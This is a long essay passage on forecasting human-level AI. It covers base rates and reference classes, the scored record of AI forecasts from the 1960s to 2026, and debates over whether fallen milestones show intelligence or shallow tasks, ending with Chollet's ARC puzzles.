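A forecaster estimates a base rate from a reference class, which is a set of past cases. Every goal belongs to many reference classes. Human-level cognition, for example, is a goal of a well-funded field, a technology that would transform work, and a very old ambition. Reviewers of one forecasting report suggested a class of "crazy-hard ancient ambitions" that included immortality, teleportation, cheap gold from lead and flying to the Moon. Of these, only flying to the Moon has been achieved. The rules of probability don't determine which class is right, and a forecaster who picks one after seeing its success rate reintroduces the selection effect.

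That report is Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), which is probably the most careful attempt to apply base rates to the problem. His target is a set of programs that can do virtually any mental task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He treats each year of serious AI research since 1956 as a trial that might have produced it. If the first trial had a chance of 1/*N*, and *n* trials have failed, the chance for the next trial is

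1 / (*N* + *n*/*v*),

where *v* controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. Davidson mostly sets *v* to 1.

The simplest choice is a first-trial chance of one half, which Pierre-Simon Laplace's classic rule for unknown probabilities would give. This would have implied a 91% chance of success within the first decade, and Davidson rejects it as absurd. His central choice is 1/300. Research had failed for 64 years by the end of 2020, so the chance for 2021 was 1/(300 + 64) = 1/364. The chance of failing in all sixteen years from 2021 to 2036 is

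363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379 ≈ 0.958,

which leaves a 4.2% chance of success by 2036.

Reference classes come in when he chooses *N*. The right-hand column below applies the same formula to each choice.

| Reference class | First-trial chance | Chance by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious goals of scientific fields, optimistic reading | 1/50 | 12% |
| The same, more cautious reading | 1/300 | 4.2% |
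| Technologies that transformed work and society | At most 1/130 | At most 7.7% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 6.4% |

Davidson considers the class of ambitious scientific goals the most informative. His supplement *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying* lists examples such as the atomic bomb, antibiotics, the periodic table and the steam engine. They took 78 years on average, from 15 for the bomb to almost 150 for steam to become the dominant source of power in America. He admits that he chose them because they succeeded, so he divides the first-trial chance by three. This correction is a judgement, because he has no count of failed research programmes, like the reader of the anecdote book, who has no count of failed goals.

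The estimate also depends on what counts as a trial. With the same central assumptions, counting researchers' working years instead of calendar years raises it from 4% to 8%, and counting growth in computing power raises it to 15%. Davidson settles on about 8% and considers anything from 1% to 18% plausible. He calls all his arguments from reference classes fairly weak.

Davidson says his framework deliberately excludes evidence about how close researchers are to success. If we carry the central calculation forward to the end of 2026, six more years have passed without success and ten remain, so the chance of success by 2036 falls to 1 − 369/379, or 2.6%. During those six years AI went from struggling with school mathematics to helping a mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis, but the formula counts each year as one more failure. In 2021 Davidson thought the exclusion made the framework's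 near-term figures too high, but by 2026 it was more likely to make them too low.

Davidson's estimates are still a useful test of the track-record argument, because he uses much the same kind of evidence and tries to correct for the missing failures. He concludes that it would be unreasonable to rule out success within a century of trying. This is much weaker than the claim that success is probable soon, or that experts' current estimates are too pessimistic.

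### Birds, brains and the Sun

One real example is enough to prove that something is possible, no matter how we chose it, so the proof doesn't require a track record. A bird proves that something heavier than air can fly, and a human brain proves that a physical object weighing about 1.4 kilograms can have human-level cognition.

How much an example proves depends on how closely it matches the goal. The heaviest living birds that fly weigh about as much as a small child, so birds alone could not refute Newcomb, who doubted that a machine could carry a man. The brain is a better match because it has the abilities in question. But it is made of living cells, and *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying* concedes that the brain doesn't show whether anything non-biological could do the same. Most people who think the brain works by ordinary physics will find it very unlikely that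 only living things could have these abilities, but they are relying on an argument about physics as well as the example.

An existence proof doesn't help predict when people will build something. People had always been able to watch birds fly, yet in 1903 the New York Times's estimate for human flight, based on the evolution of wings, was off by a million years or more. Physicists had worked out the main fusion reactions that power the Sun by 1939, but more than eighty years later nobody had built a fusion power station.

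## What does the full record of AI forecasts show?

People have been forecasting AI for almost seventy years, and several researchers have collected and scored the results, so we no longer have to rely on anecdotes. In the 1960s, the field's best-known founders expected human-level machines decades too soon. Since about 2022, most forecasters have underestimated AI progress. Neither error was universal, and the size of each depends partly on whose forecasts the researchers chose to score.

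### What the founders expected

Herbert Simon, whose forecast about chess was thirty years too early, wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do". Writers often date the line to 1965, when he reprinted it in a book. Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that by 1978 machines would be designing better machines and causing explosive progress in science. By 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994, give or take ten years.

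To find out how typical this was, Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, read histories of the field and traced many famous forecasts to their sources. He had the impression that some, but not all, of the earliest researchers thought human-level AI might take only a couple of decades, and that optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973. One reason for this optimism was the belief that understanding great chess playing would mean understanding the core of human thought.

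He also found that people exaggerate some of the best-known examples. In the same 1960 essay, Simon expected people to keep their advantage in jobs that involve rough physical surroundings or face-to-face contact. That makes his employment forecast more modest, but his technical claim was still wrong. In the most extreme quotation, from a 1970 Life magazine article, Minsky is quoted as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it. His denial is easy to believe, because the reporter also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and wrote that a robot that could barely get down a straight corridor was ready to roam the Moon for months.

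In a 1972 survey, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI estimated when computers would show adult human intelligence. Of these, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. The first two periods had passed by 2022, so about 59% of respondents were too early. The largest group's estimate could still prove right.

After that, hardly anyone published a date for human-level AI. Muehlhauser knew of only three individual forecasts published between 1971 and 1992. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to one narrow job. Older researchers warned their colleagues against repeating the promises of the 1960s. The claim that AI researchers have always promised human-level machines within twenty years is wrong about this period.

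### Twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested that accusation on a database of 257 predictions, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. They reduced each date to a single year, using the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range. Of the 62 expert dates, 21 (34%) were 16 to 25 years after the forecast, as were 13 of the 33 dates (39%) from journalists and other non-experts. The 15 forecasts that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

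Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise had not detectably improved the forecasts. They had expected this, because people develop good judgement when they quickly learn whether they were right, and nobody forecasting human-level AI had ever had that feedback. They also tested a theory that forecasters predict AI will arrive at the end of their own lives, just in time to save them. The data fit the theory poorly, as only 12 of 55 predicted dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

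The sample is less varied than it looks. Muehlhauser examined 65 forecasts collected for the same institute and found that about 70% came from three groups: the field's founders, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Researchers who thought human-level AI was a long way off also had less reason to publish a date.

A forecast of "twenty years" can be right even when it is made out of habit. If human-level AI arrived in 2032, everyone who said "twenty years" in 2012 would have been right, even if they had reasoned no better than the people who said it in 1970.

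### Asking researchers directly

Surveys reach people who would never have published a forecast. Müller and Bostrom polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). A larger series of surveys began with *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) and grew into a survey of 2,778 researchers, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

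| Year of survey | Who answered | What machines would have to do | Date with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Four groups of experts | Most human professions, at least as well as a typical person | 2040–2050 |
| 2016 | 352 authors from two leading conferences, 21% of those invited | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 |
| 2022 | About 740 authors from the same two conferences, a 17% response | The same | 2060 |
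| 2023 | 2,778 authors from six conferences and journals, of whom 1,714 got this question | The same | 2047 |

Small changes in wording moved these dates a long way. Grace and her colleagues asked some respondents when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, instead of every *task*. Machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, yet the dates for occupations were much later, at 2138 in the 2016 survey, 2164 in 2022 and 2116 in 2023. The form of the answer also mattered. In 2023, researchers who were asked to name the year with a 50% chance put it 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied 34 years. By comparison, the combined date moved by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released.

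The surveys also covered narrower milestones, which are more useful here because many have now happened. The writer Scott Alexander graded 32 of them in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023). By his count, the 2016 panel's dates were too early for six milestones and too late for six, as you would expect from unbiased forecasters. But nine milestones came sooner than the 2022 panel expected and none came later. Eight of those nine came before the date by which the panel had given them even a 10% chance of happening.

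Some of the nine had already happened when the researchers answered, which may have confused them. But ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed and met five milestones that they had placed four to ten years away.

Alexander suspects that respondents judged how hard each task sounded, then guessed about three years for easy tasks, five to ten for medium ones and fifty for hard ones. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical date moved back by three years. Guessing this way worked in 2016 but failed in 2022, when the medium tasks were months away or already done.

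Even the good result from 2016 depends on how the survey answers are analysed. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that researchers have to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps involve judgement. For AI writing a high-school essay, Alexander used a median date of 2023, the year he counted the milestone as met. Grace and colleagues' published figure from the same survey was 2026, which would make the forecast three years too late.

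### A great theorem by 2054

The largest error among the scored forecasts was about mathematics. In 2016, researchers expected AI to take until 2066 to prove theorems fit for the top journals. Alexander could not yet count that as a mistake in 2023, but AI was proving such theorems by 2026, forty years early.

In the 2023 survey, the combined estimate for when AI could feasibly solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was 27 years, or about 2050. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. More than 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences gave a median date of about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

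The Riemann hypothesis, one of the prize problems, was resolved in November 2026, less than two years after the survey. *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) lists it with the Navier–Stokes problems and Erdős's unit distance conjecture among the problems resolved that year with substantial help from AI. Alpöge guided Claude for months, so a strict judge could say that AI did not solve the hypothesis alone. That might justify dating the milestone a year or two later, but hardly 28 years later.

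Some forecasts came closer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 panel in which a quarter of the experts put the chance of AI solving a prize problem by 2040 at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%. Todd had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He thought there might be a wide gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new insights. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted in July 2025 that AI would make this kind of progress, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

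Armstrong and Sotala had used the Riemann hypothesis in 2012 as an example of a problem whose solution date is very hard to predict. They argued that work is fairly predictable when it needs only effort and money, but not when it needs a new idea. They were right that such solutions are hard to predict, but that uncertainty should have produced a wide range of predicted dates, including some early ones.

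### Scoring tests and time horizons

In 2022, 169 specialists and superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records at predicting world events, took part in a forecasting tournament about threats to humanity. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Superforecasters had given the four AI results that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists had given them 24.6%. One was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, to which superforecasters had given 2.3% and specialists 8.6%. The other three were scores on tests of language models.

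These forecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and specialists expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than a formula that extended the current trend.

AI enthusiasts were good at predicting AI's test results a year ahead. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, most of whom had heard of the survey through an AI newsletter or on X. Half of them expected machines to surpass human workers at every task by 2030.

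| Test | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Score at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple jobs on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

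Epoch AI treats Cybench as the only benchmark where forecasters clearly underestimated the final score. Some guessed low because they thought companies would avoid publishing evidence that their models were good at hacking. Epoch AI first recorded too low a final score for OSWorld, and the corrected score shows that forecasters underestimated it too, but by less.

Epoch AI also runs FrontierMath, whose problems have answers that a computer can check. Forecasts of AI's scores on it varied greatly between forecasters. In August 2025, Todd joined a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. He was more optimistic than most of the panel, forecasting that AI would reach 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Months earlier, the newsletter readers had predicted a higher score for the end of 2025 than Todd did for the end of 2026. AI scored about 40% by the end of 2025 and 94%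 by September 2026. Todd also underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, where he forecast 23% for the end of 2026 but AI reached 53% a year earlier.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and because he couldn't tell whether the new pace would last, he often chose a figure halfway between the fast trend and the old one. He also thought of gains in percentage points, although low scores on hard tests tend to grow by multiplication. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so the equivalent rise from 10% is to 20%, not 12%.

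METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. In January 2026 the best model succeeded half the time on software tasks that take people about five hours. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by December. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls that she forecast 24 hours to allow for a faster recent trend. The next model, released two and a half months after the previous record-holder, had a horizon of about 12 hours. In March she raised her guess for the end of the year to over 100 hours.

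Cotra's January forecast required the time horizon to double about every five months, but it rose from 5 hours to 12 in two and a half months, which means doubling about every two. The measurement is very uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the low end would mean almost no progress. She found the individual results more persuasive. Of 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, the new model solved 14 at least some of the time. Her correction seems reasonable, but it is also an untested forecast, and she doubted that METR could build enough long tasks to test it.

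A broader group made a similar error that spring. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, experts, superforecasters and the public all expected the horizon at an 80% success rate to reach between 3 and 4 hours by the end of 2026. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, but Todd dates the first three-hour result to that month. METR added a new model to its results on 8 May, while the survey was still open.

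One prominent forecast instead overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI progressing to superintelligence by the end of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own scenario and found that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, twelve months of progress in the scenario take about eighteen months in reality. By July 2026 they had raised the estimate to about 75%, or sixteen months.

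That figure depends on how the team combined the predictions. Averages across categories such as revenue, computing power and test scores were between 58% and 66%, but the average over individual predictions was 75% and the median was 84%. Scores for repairing software reached 74.5% in mid-2025, against a forecast of 85%. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace in the team's central model, but at 0.66 times the pace in a graph the team had originally published with an error.

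### Money, use and jobs

Forecasters underestimated revenue more consistently than test scores. The 421 people in the 2025 survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of that year, and it reached $30.4 billion. An outdated starting figure in the survey explains part of the error. But Epoch AI calculates that tripling the correct figure, about $6.4 billion, would still have given only $19 billion, while actual revenue grew nearly fivefold. Superforecasters later expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* was slightly low on OpenAI's revenue for 2025.

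The error was smaller for everyday use. Most of Todd's fellow panellists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and it assisted with 5.7%. He and most other forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic output by late 2026, and he sees none so far. The 2016 researchers' dates for automating truck driving (2027) and retail work (2031) have yet to arrive.

Bold public predictions about work have done badly. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) covers what it calls the loudest forecasts. Five had been settled by September, and only the one predicting an Olympiad gold medal had come true. The failures included Hinton's forecast about radiologists, a forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, and another that AI agents would join the workforce by 2025. The newsletter readers also overestimated public alarm, predicting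 that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, when only about 0.6% did.

These results fit Epoch AI's distinction between test scores and AI's effects outside the laboratory. Test scores come from tidy tasks with quick feedback, and forecasters can extrapolate from a long series of them. Good data on AI's wider effects are scarcer. Revenue is an awkward exception, since it measures what customers will pay for and it grew faster than almost anyone predicted.

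### A bias or a change of speed?

| Period | Forecasters | Usual error |
|---|---|---|
| 1957–1970 | AI's best-known founders | Human-level AI decades too early |
| 1972 | 67 computer scientists | About 59% too early |
| 2016 | AI researchers, on milestones scored in 2023 | Too early and too late equally often |
| 2022 | AI researchers and superforecasters | Too late, by more among superforecasters |
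| 2024 | AI researchers, on a prize problem | About 28 years too late |
| 2025 | Newsletter readers | Small on most tests, large on revenue |
| 2025 | The *AI 2027* team | Too early on most measures |
| 2025–2026 | Superforecasters and the public | Too late |
| 2025–2026 | Heads of AI companies | Slightly too early, by Todd's account |

Forecasters have underestimated AI progress in recent years, but not consistently over the full record, and those who already expected fast progress underestimated it least. Todd's rule is that what company leaders promise within six months tends to arrive in six to eighteen months.

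The recent misses also have much the same cause. Capabilities began to improve faster in 2024, so people who extended the older trend forecast too little progress in mathematics, programming and time horizons. Ten such misses are therefore closer to one surprise than to ten independent ones. If progress slowed, extending the trend would produce forecasts that were too high, as it may have done for AI's founders when early programs improved quickly and then stalled.

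### When the scoring happens

Even these scorings are subject to selection, because forecasts that are too low can be identified sooner than those that are too high. A forecast that AI will reach 32% by December is too low as soon as AI reaches 33%, but a forecast of 95% can't count as too high until December is over. If somebody checks ten year-end forecasts in October, of which five will prove too low and five too high, events may already have overtaken four of the low ones while all five high ones are still open. The count would then be four underestimates and no overestimates. Todd scored in October and Cotra in March. When Todd wrote, his own forecast that the leading companies' revenue would reach $225 billion by the end of 2026 was still open, and he thinks it may be too high.

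Todd, Cotra, and Lifland and Kokotajlo were also grading themselves. They deserve credit for publishing their mistakes, but forecasters with a striking miss have more to write about than those who were roughly right. AI Forecast Ledger has the opposite bias because it favors prominent predictions, and modest forecasts seldom become famous.

The 2022 tournament and the survey for 2025 are safer evidence because their organisers fixed the questions and dates in advance. Forecasters in the tournament still greatly underestimated AI, so early scoring can't explain the whole pattern. The survey respondents, who were unusually confident about AI, made mostly accurate forecasts of its test scores.

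*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that the surveys of researchers may be biased too, because they may attract people who are optimistic about the field. If so, the researchers who didn't reply probably expected a great theorem even later than 2054.

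## When a milestone falls, was intelligence easy or was the task shallow?

When a machine does something that people thought required intelligence, they can conclude either that intelligence is easier to build than they thought or that the task is shallow. A shallow task is one that a machine can do with little of the ability that people bring to it. The track-record argument relies on the first conclusion, while AI's critics usually draw the second. The event alone can't settle the dispute, because it makes both conclusions more probable.

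Suppose that before the 1997 chess match, someone gives a 30% chance that human-level cognition is fairly easy to build and, separately, a 50% chance that winning the chess title requires most of it. If winning requires most of that cognition and it is hard to build, a machine has a 10% chance of winning by 1997. Otherwise, the chance is 80%. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting probability of each case by the chance of a win in that case, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

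| Human-level cognition | Champion chess | Before the match | After a win | If the winner can do nothing else | If the winner also learns many unrelated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to build | Requires it | 15% | 22% | 3% | 60% |
| Easy to build | Shallow | 15% | 22% | 29% | 7% |
| Hard to build | Requires it | 35% | 6% | 1% | 18% |
| Hard to build | Shallow | 35% | 50% | 67% | 16% |

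The win counts against only the case in which human-level cognition is hard to build and chess requires it. It raises the probability that such cognition is easy to build from 30% to 43%, and the probability that chess is shallow from 50% to 72%. People who disagreed about chess beforehand will also disagree about what the win means. Someone certain that chess required human-level cognition would raise their probability that such cognition is easy to build from 30% to 77%, while someone certain that chess was shallow would stay at 30%.

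The last two columns show how a machine's other abilities help separate the lessons. The assumed chance that the winner is useless at everything else is 90% if the game is shallow and 10% if it is deep. If the winner can do nothing else, the probability that cognition is easy falls back to 32%. If it also learns many unrelated tasks, that probability rises to 67%. It also helps to know how much practice the machine needed, how much knowledge its designers built in, and whether it can cope with a change of rules.

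Deep Blue could play chess and do nothing else. In the 1970s the psychologist Allen Newell expected a chess machine to need planning, perception, memory and several kinds of learning, because human players use them all. François Chollet explains in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) why skill at chess is evidence of general ability in a person but not in a machine. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have a general ability to learn, and could have used it to learn something else. A machine can play well without that ability because its designers can build the skill in directly.

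### Trees, aircraft and the Moon

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel coined the term "first-step fallacy" for the belief that early successes in AI are steps on a path to human-level machines. Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who lost to Mac Hack Six, took up the criticism. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared the belief to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards a Moon landing.

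Comparing AI research to climbing a tree to reach the Moon is persuasive because we already know how far away the Moon is and that trees don't grow that high. Nobody knows the equivalent facts about AI. Some first steps do lead to the goal through gradual improvement. The Wrights flew 852 feet, and decades of refinement led to aeroplanes that crossed oceans. The Dreyfus brothers were right that an early success doesn't show whether continuing the same way will reach the goal. But for the same reason, they shouldn't have been sure that AI researchers were climbing a tree.

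In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) lists the first-step fallacy among four mistakes that make AI forecasts overconfident. Another is assuming that whatever is hard for people is hard for machines. Moravec's paradox is the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 observation that computers could fairly easily match adults at draughts or on intelligence tests, but could hardly match a one-year-old at perception and movement. His explanation was that sensing and movement had evolved over a billion years, while deliberate reasoning is only "the thinnest veneer of human thought". We don't notice how much work our brains do to recognise a face, so we underestimate the task.

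Moravec's paradox gives a reason to suspect that chess and Go are shallow tasks, since their reputation for difficulty comes from how hard people find them. It also fits some results from 2026, when AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis while leading models still miscounted objects in simple pictures. But in 2021 Mitchell listed holding a conversation among the things that come easily to people and are hardest for machines, and ChatGPT was conversing with the public by the end of 2022. The paradox is therefore an unreliable guide to which tasks machines will master last.

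Mitchell also warns that names can mislead. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that a researcher who calls part of a program "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what needs proving. He suggested calling it "G0034" and seeing whether anyone still thought it understood. Test names can mislead in the same way. A program that beats people on a "reading comprehension" test may have done so by exploiting statistical quirks in the questions rather than by understanding the text.

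The last of the four mistakes Mitchell identifies is to think that intelligence is all in the brain, when human thought also depends on the body and emotions. This is weaker support for her case, because it describes how people think, and a machine might reach the same results differently. The systems behind the mathematical results of 2026 had no bodies. Mitchell suggested that AI mainly lacked common sense, which includes an infant's basic grasp of space, time, causes and other people, and the ability to apply it in new situations.

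The roboticist Rodney Brooks gives a more detailed version of the monkey story in *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, written around 2020. He compares the AI of 1956 to about 2010 to balloons, kites and gliders, and deep learning to the light engine that made powered flight possible. He expects AI to change the world as much as aircraft did. But he compares reaching human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon, which takes a rocket. Rockets work on different principles, so engineers will never get to the Moon by improving aircraft.

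Brooks adds that we don't know how strong the gravity is in this analogy. If Earth had twice its diameter and the same density, its surface gravity would double, and the speed needed to reach orbit would roughly double too. Under the assumptions used earlier for staged rockets, cargo would fall from about 1.5% of lift-off mass on a two-stage rocket to about 0.02% on a four-stage one. Two hundred years ago, nobody knew enough chemistry and physics to say whether rockets could escape Earth. Brooks thinks we know as little now about what human-level intelligence requires.

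Brooks admits that he held this belief before he looked for an analogy. One reader replied that the way to the Moon is empty space, whereas the way to human-level AI should be full of useful fragments of minds, each of which would teach us something. Brooks also gives no test for telling a rocket from a better aircraft. Since he wrote, companies have trained language models by reinforcement learning and built systems that run programs, check their own work and continue for hours. Readers can count these as better aircraft and conclude that Brooks underestimated aircraft, or count them as a new invention and conclude that he was right.

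### Buying skill

Chollet's criticism is more precise. He argues that engineers can reach any level of skill at a fixed task by supplying enough built-in knowledge or training data. Deep Blue's designers mostly used built-in knowledge. To show what data can do, he imagines a table that stores a good action for each of a huge number of situations. In a new situation, the system finds the most similar one in the table and copies its action. If engineers can generate unlimited data, as they can for a video game, even this crude system will eventually play superbly. But it will still do badly in any situation unlike those in the table.

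One of his real examples is OpenAI Five, which learned the team video game Dota 2. It practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top players. But it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it.

Chollet therefore accepts something close to the learner claim for any task that allows unlimited practice, though he doubts that anyone can collect enough data for a task like driving. But he denies that such successes bring human-level cognition closer, because he sees intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience and built-in knowledge into new skills. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself. A person who played ten games a day for twenty years would play 73,000, about one six-hundredth as many. By this measure, a grandmaster could be more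 intelligent than AlphaZero even if AlphaZero won every game between them.

In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker grants that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that so broad a notion as intelligence can be reduced to efficiency. Learning efficiency also doesn't matter to someone who only needs the task done, and Chollet himself says that skill is the right measure if the task is the end goal.

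In *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet describes a "shortcut rule", which says that people who pursue a single measure of success sacrifice everything it leaves out. In 2009 Netflix paid a $1 million prize for the most accurate film recommendations, then never used the winning system because it was too complex. Chollet argues that the same happens in AI, where engineers will always choose an unintelligent solution to a particular task because it is always easier to build than a general intelligence.

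That described Deep Blue well, but it is less convincing now. Once a company has a general model, trying it on another task may take only a prompt, while a specialised program has to be built from scratch, so the general model can be the shortcut. OpenAI got most of its October 2026 mathematical results from one model, using a single prompt for each.

### Are people general?

Chollet also doubts that human intelligence is general in any absolute sense. People are nearly as good as the best methods at finding the shortest route through a small set of points on a page. But when asked for the longest route, they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. We evolved with good reason to look for short routes but no reason to look for long ones.

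Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, go further and deny that human intelligence is general in any meaningful way. They argue that Magnus Carlsen seems brilliant at chess only because other people are so bad at it, and that an ordinary computer plays far better. Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk reply that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have finite time and memory, and can handle only a tiny share of possible tasks.

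They are probably right about that, but it matters little to forecasts of human-level cognition, which requires only the range of abilities that people have. Their proposal that researchers aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence" is more useful. Such a system could learn to exceed people at anything people can do, and also learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills. This avoids an endless checklist of tasks, and it comes close to Chollet's definition of intelligence without using human performance as the standard.

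Goldfeder and colleagues also predict that specialists will beat generalists, since a system with limited resources has to divide them among its tasks. They suggest using different AIs to fold proteins and laundry. That is plausible when resources are tight, and the no free lunch theorems rule out a single best method for every conceivable task. But they acknowledge that real tasks share a lot of structure, so practice at one can help with another.

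Their doubts about today's language models look weaker. They say that errors grow exponentially as a model writes. One of them, Yann LeCun, has argued that if each token has a chance *e* of being wrong, the chance that *n* tokens are all right is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. Claude produced 14 million tokens when it found its algorithm for 3-SAT. If even one token in a million were a fatal error, a run of that length would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of success under this formula. The formula fails because a model can notice a mistake, abandon the attempt and try something else.

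### Moving the goalposts

Defenders of AI have long complained that critics redefine intelligence after each success. The historian Pamela McCorduck wrote that each time a program did something new, such as playing draughts or solving informal problems, a chorus of critics said it wasn't thinking. Chollet replies that the intelligence was in the researchers who wrote the program, and that people mistake the product of intelligence for the process because the two occur together in a human player.

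Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox*, an essay from about 2023, gives a more sympathetic account of why people move the goalposts. Until somebody built a chess machine, the only known chess players were people, who could also do everything else that people do. Building the machine showed how little of human thought chess needed. Similarly, a self-driving car must be able to stay in its lane before it can travel far enough to meet a fire crew blocking the road. On this view, redefining the goal after a success is sometimes a way of learning from it, which is consistent with the calculation about chess.

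Critics who can always redefine the goal never have to admit a mistake. A fair critic would state in advance which result would change their mind. The Second Thoughts essay came close to doing this. It argued that the tests language models were then passing were all much alike, made up of short, self-contained questions that could be answered without revision. Passing them was therefore weak evidence that a model could do a different kind of task. The author did not expect larger versions of the same models to manage long creative work. By 2026 models were finding long proofs by trying and discarding approaches, so this limit had largely gone, though their training had changed as well as their size.

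Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, has drawn both lessons. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, he guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. When Deep Blue faced Kasparov in 1996, he decided that chess didn't require thought. In 2023 he reversed his view of AI as a whole, telling an interviewer that language models had undermined his core beliefs and that machines might soon surpass people. His change of mind is modest evidence, but it counts for more than an enthusiast's opinion because he had argued the opposite for decades.

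The breadth of the newer systems is better evidence. Deep Blue, Watson and AlphaGo were each built for a single task. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, that both solved a long-standing problem about networks and finished a Pokémon game. In the calculation about chess, such breadth favours the lesson that cognition is easier to build. A sceptic can still suggest that the model's training covered each area separately, so its makers gave it many skills at once. Researchers can answer that only by testing the model on something unfamiliar.

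### Puzzles that nobody has practised

Chollet designed the ARC puzzles for this purpose in 2019. Each puzzle shows three or four pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. For example, every loose block might fall to the bottom, or the largest shape might take the colour of the smallest. Every test puzzle has its own rule, and none requires language or schooling, only basic ideas such as objects and counting.

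For five years the puzzles supported Chollet's case. According to his textbook, language models grew about 50,000-fold between 2019 and 2025, but without extra reasoning at test time their scores rose only from 0% to about 10%. He expected most of the book's readers to score above 95%. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, which reasoned at length about each puzzle, reached 76% at about $200 a puzzle and 88% at over $20,000. Chollet saw this as the first sign of real adaptability in a model, but thought the cost made its performance more like cracking a code with a supercomputer.

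The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, then released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) records a winning competition score of 24%, at 20 cents a puzzle. A year later the winner scored 91%, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Test | When | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
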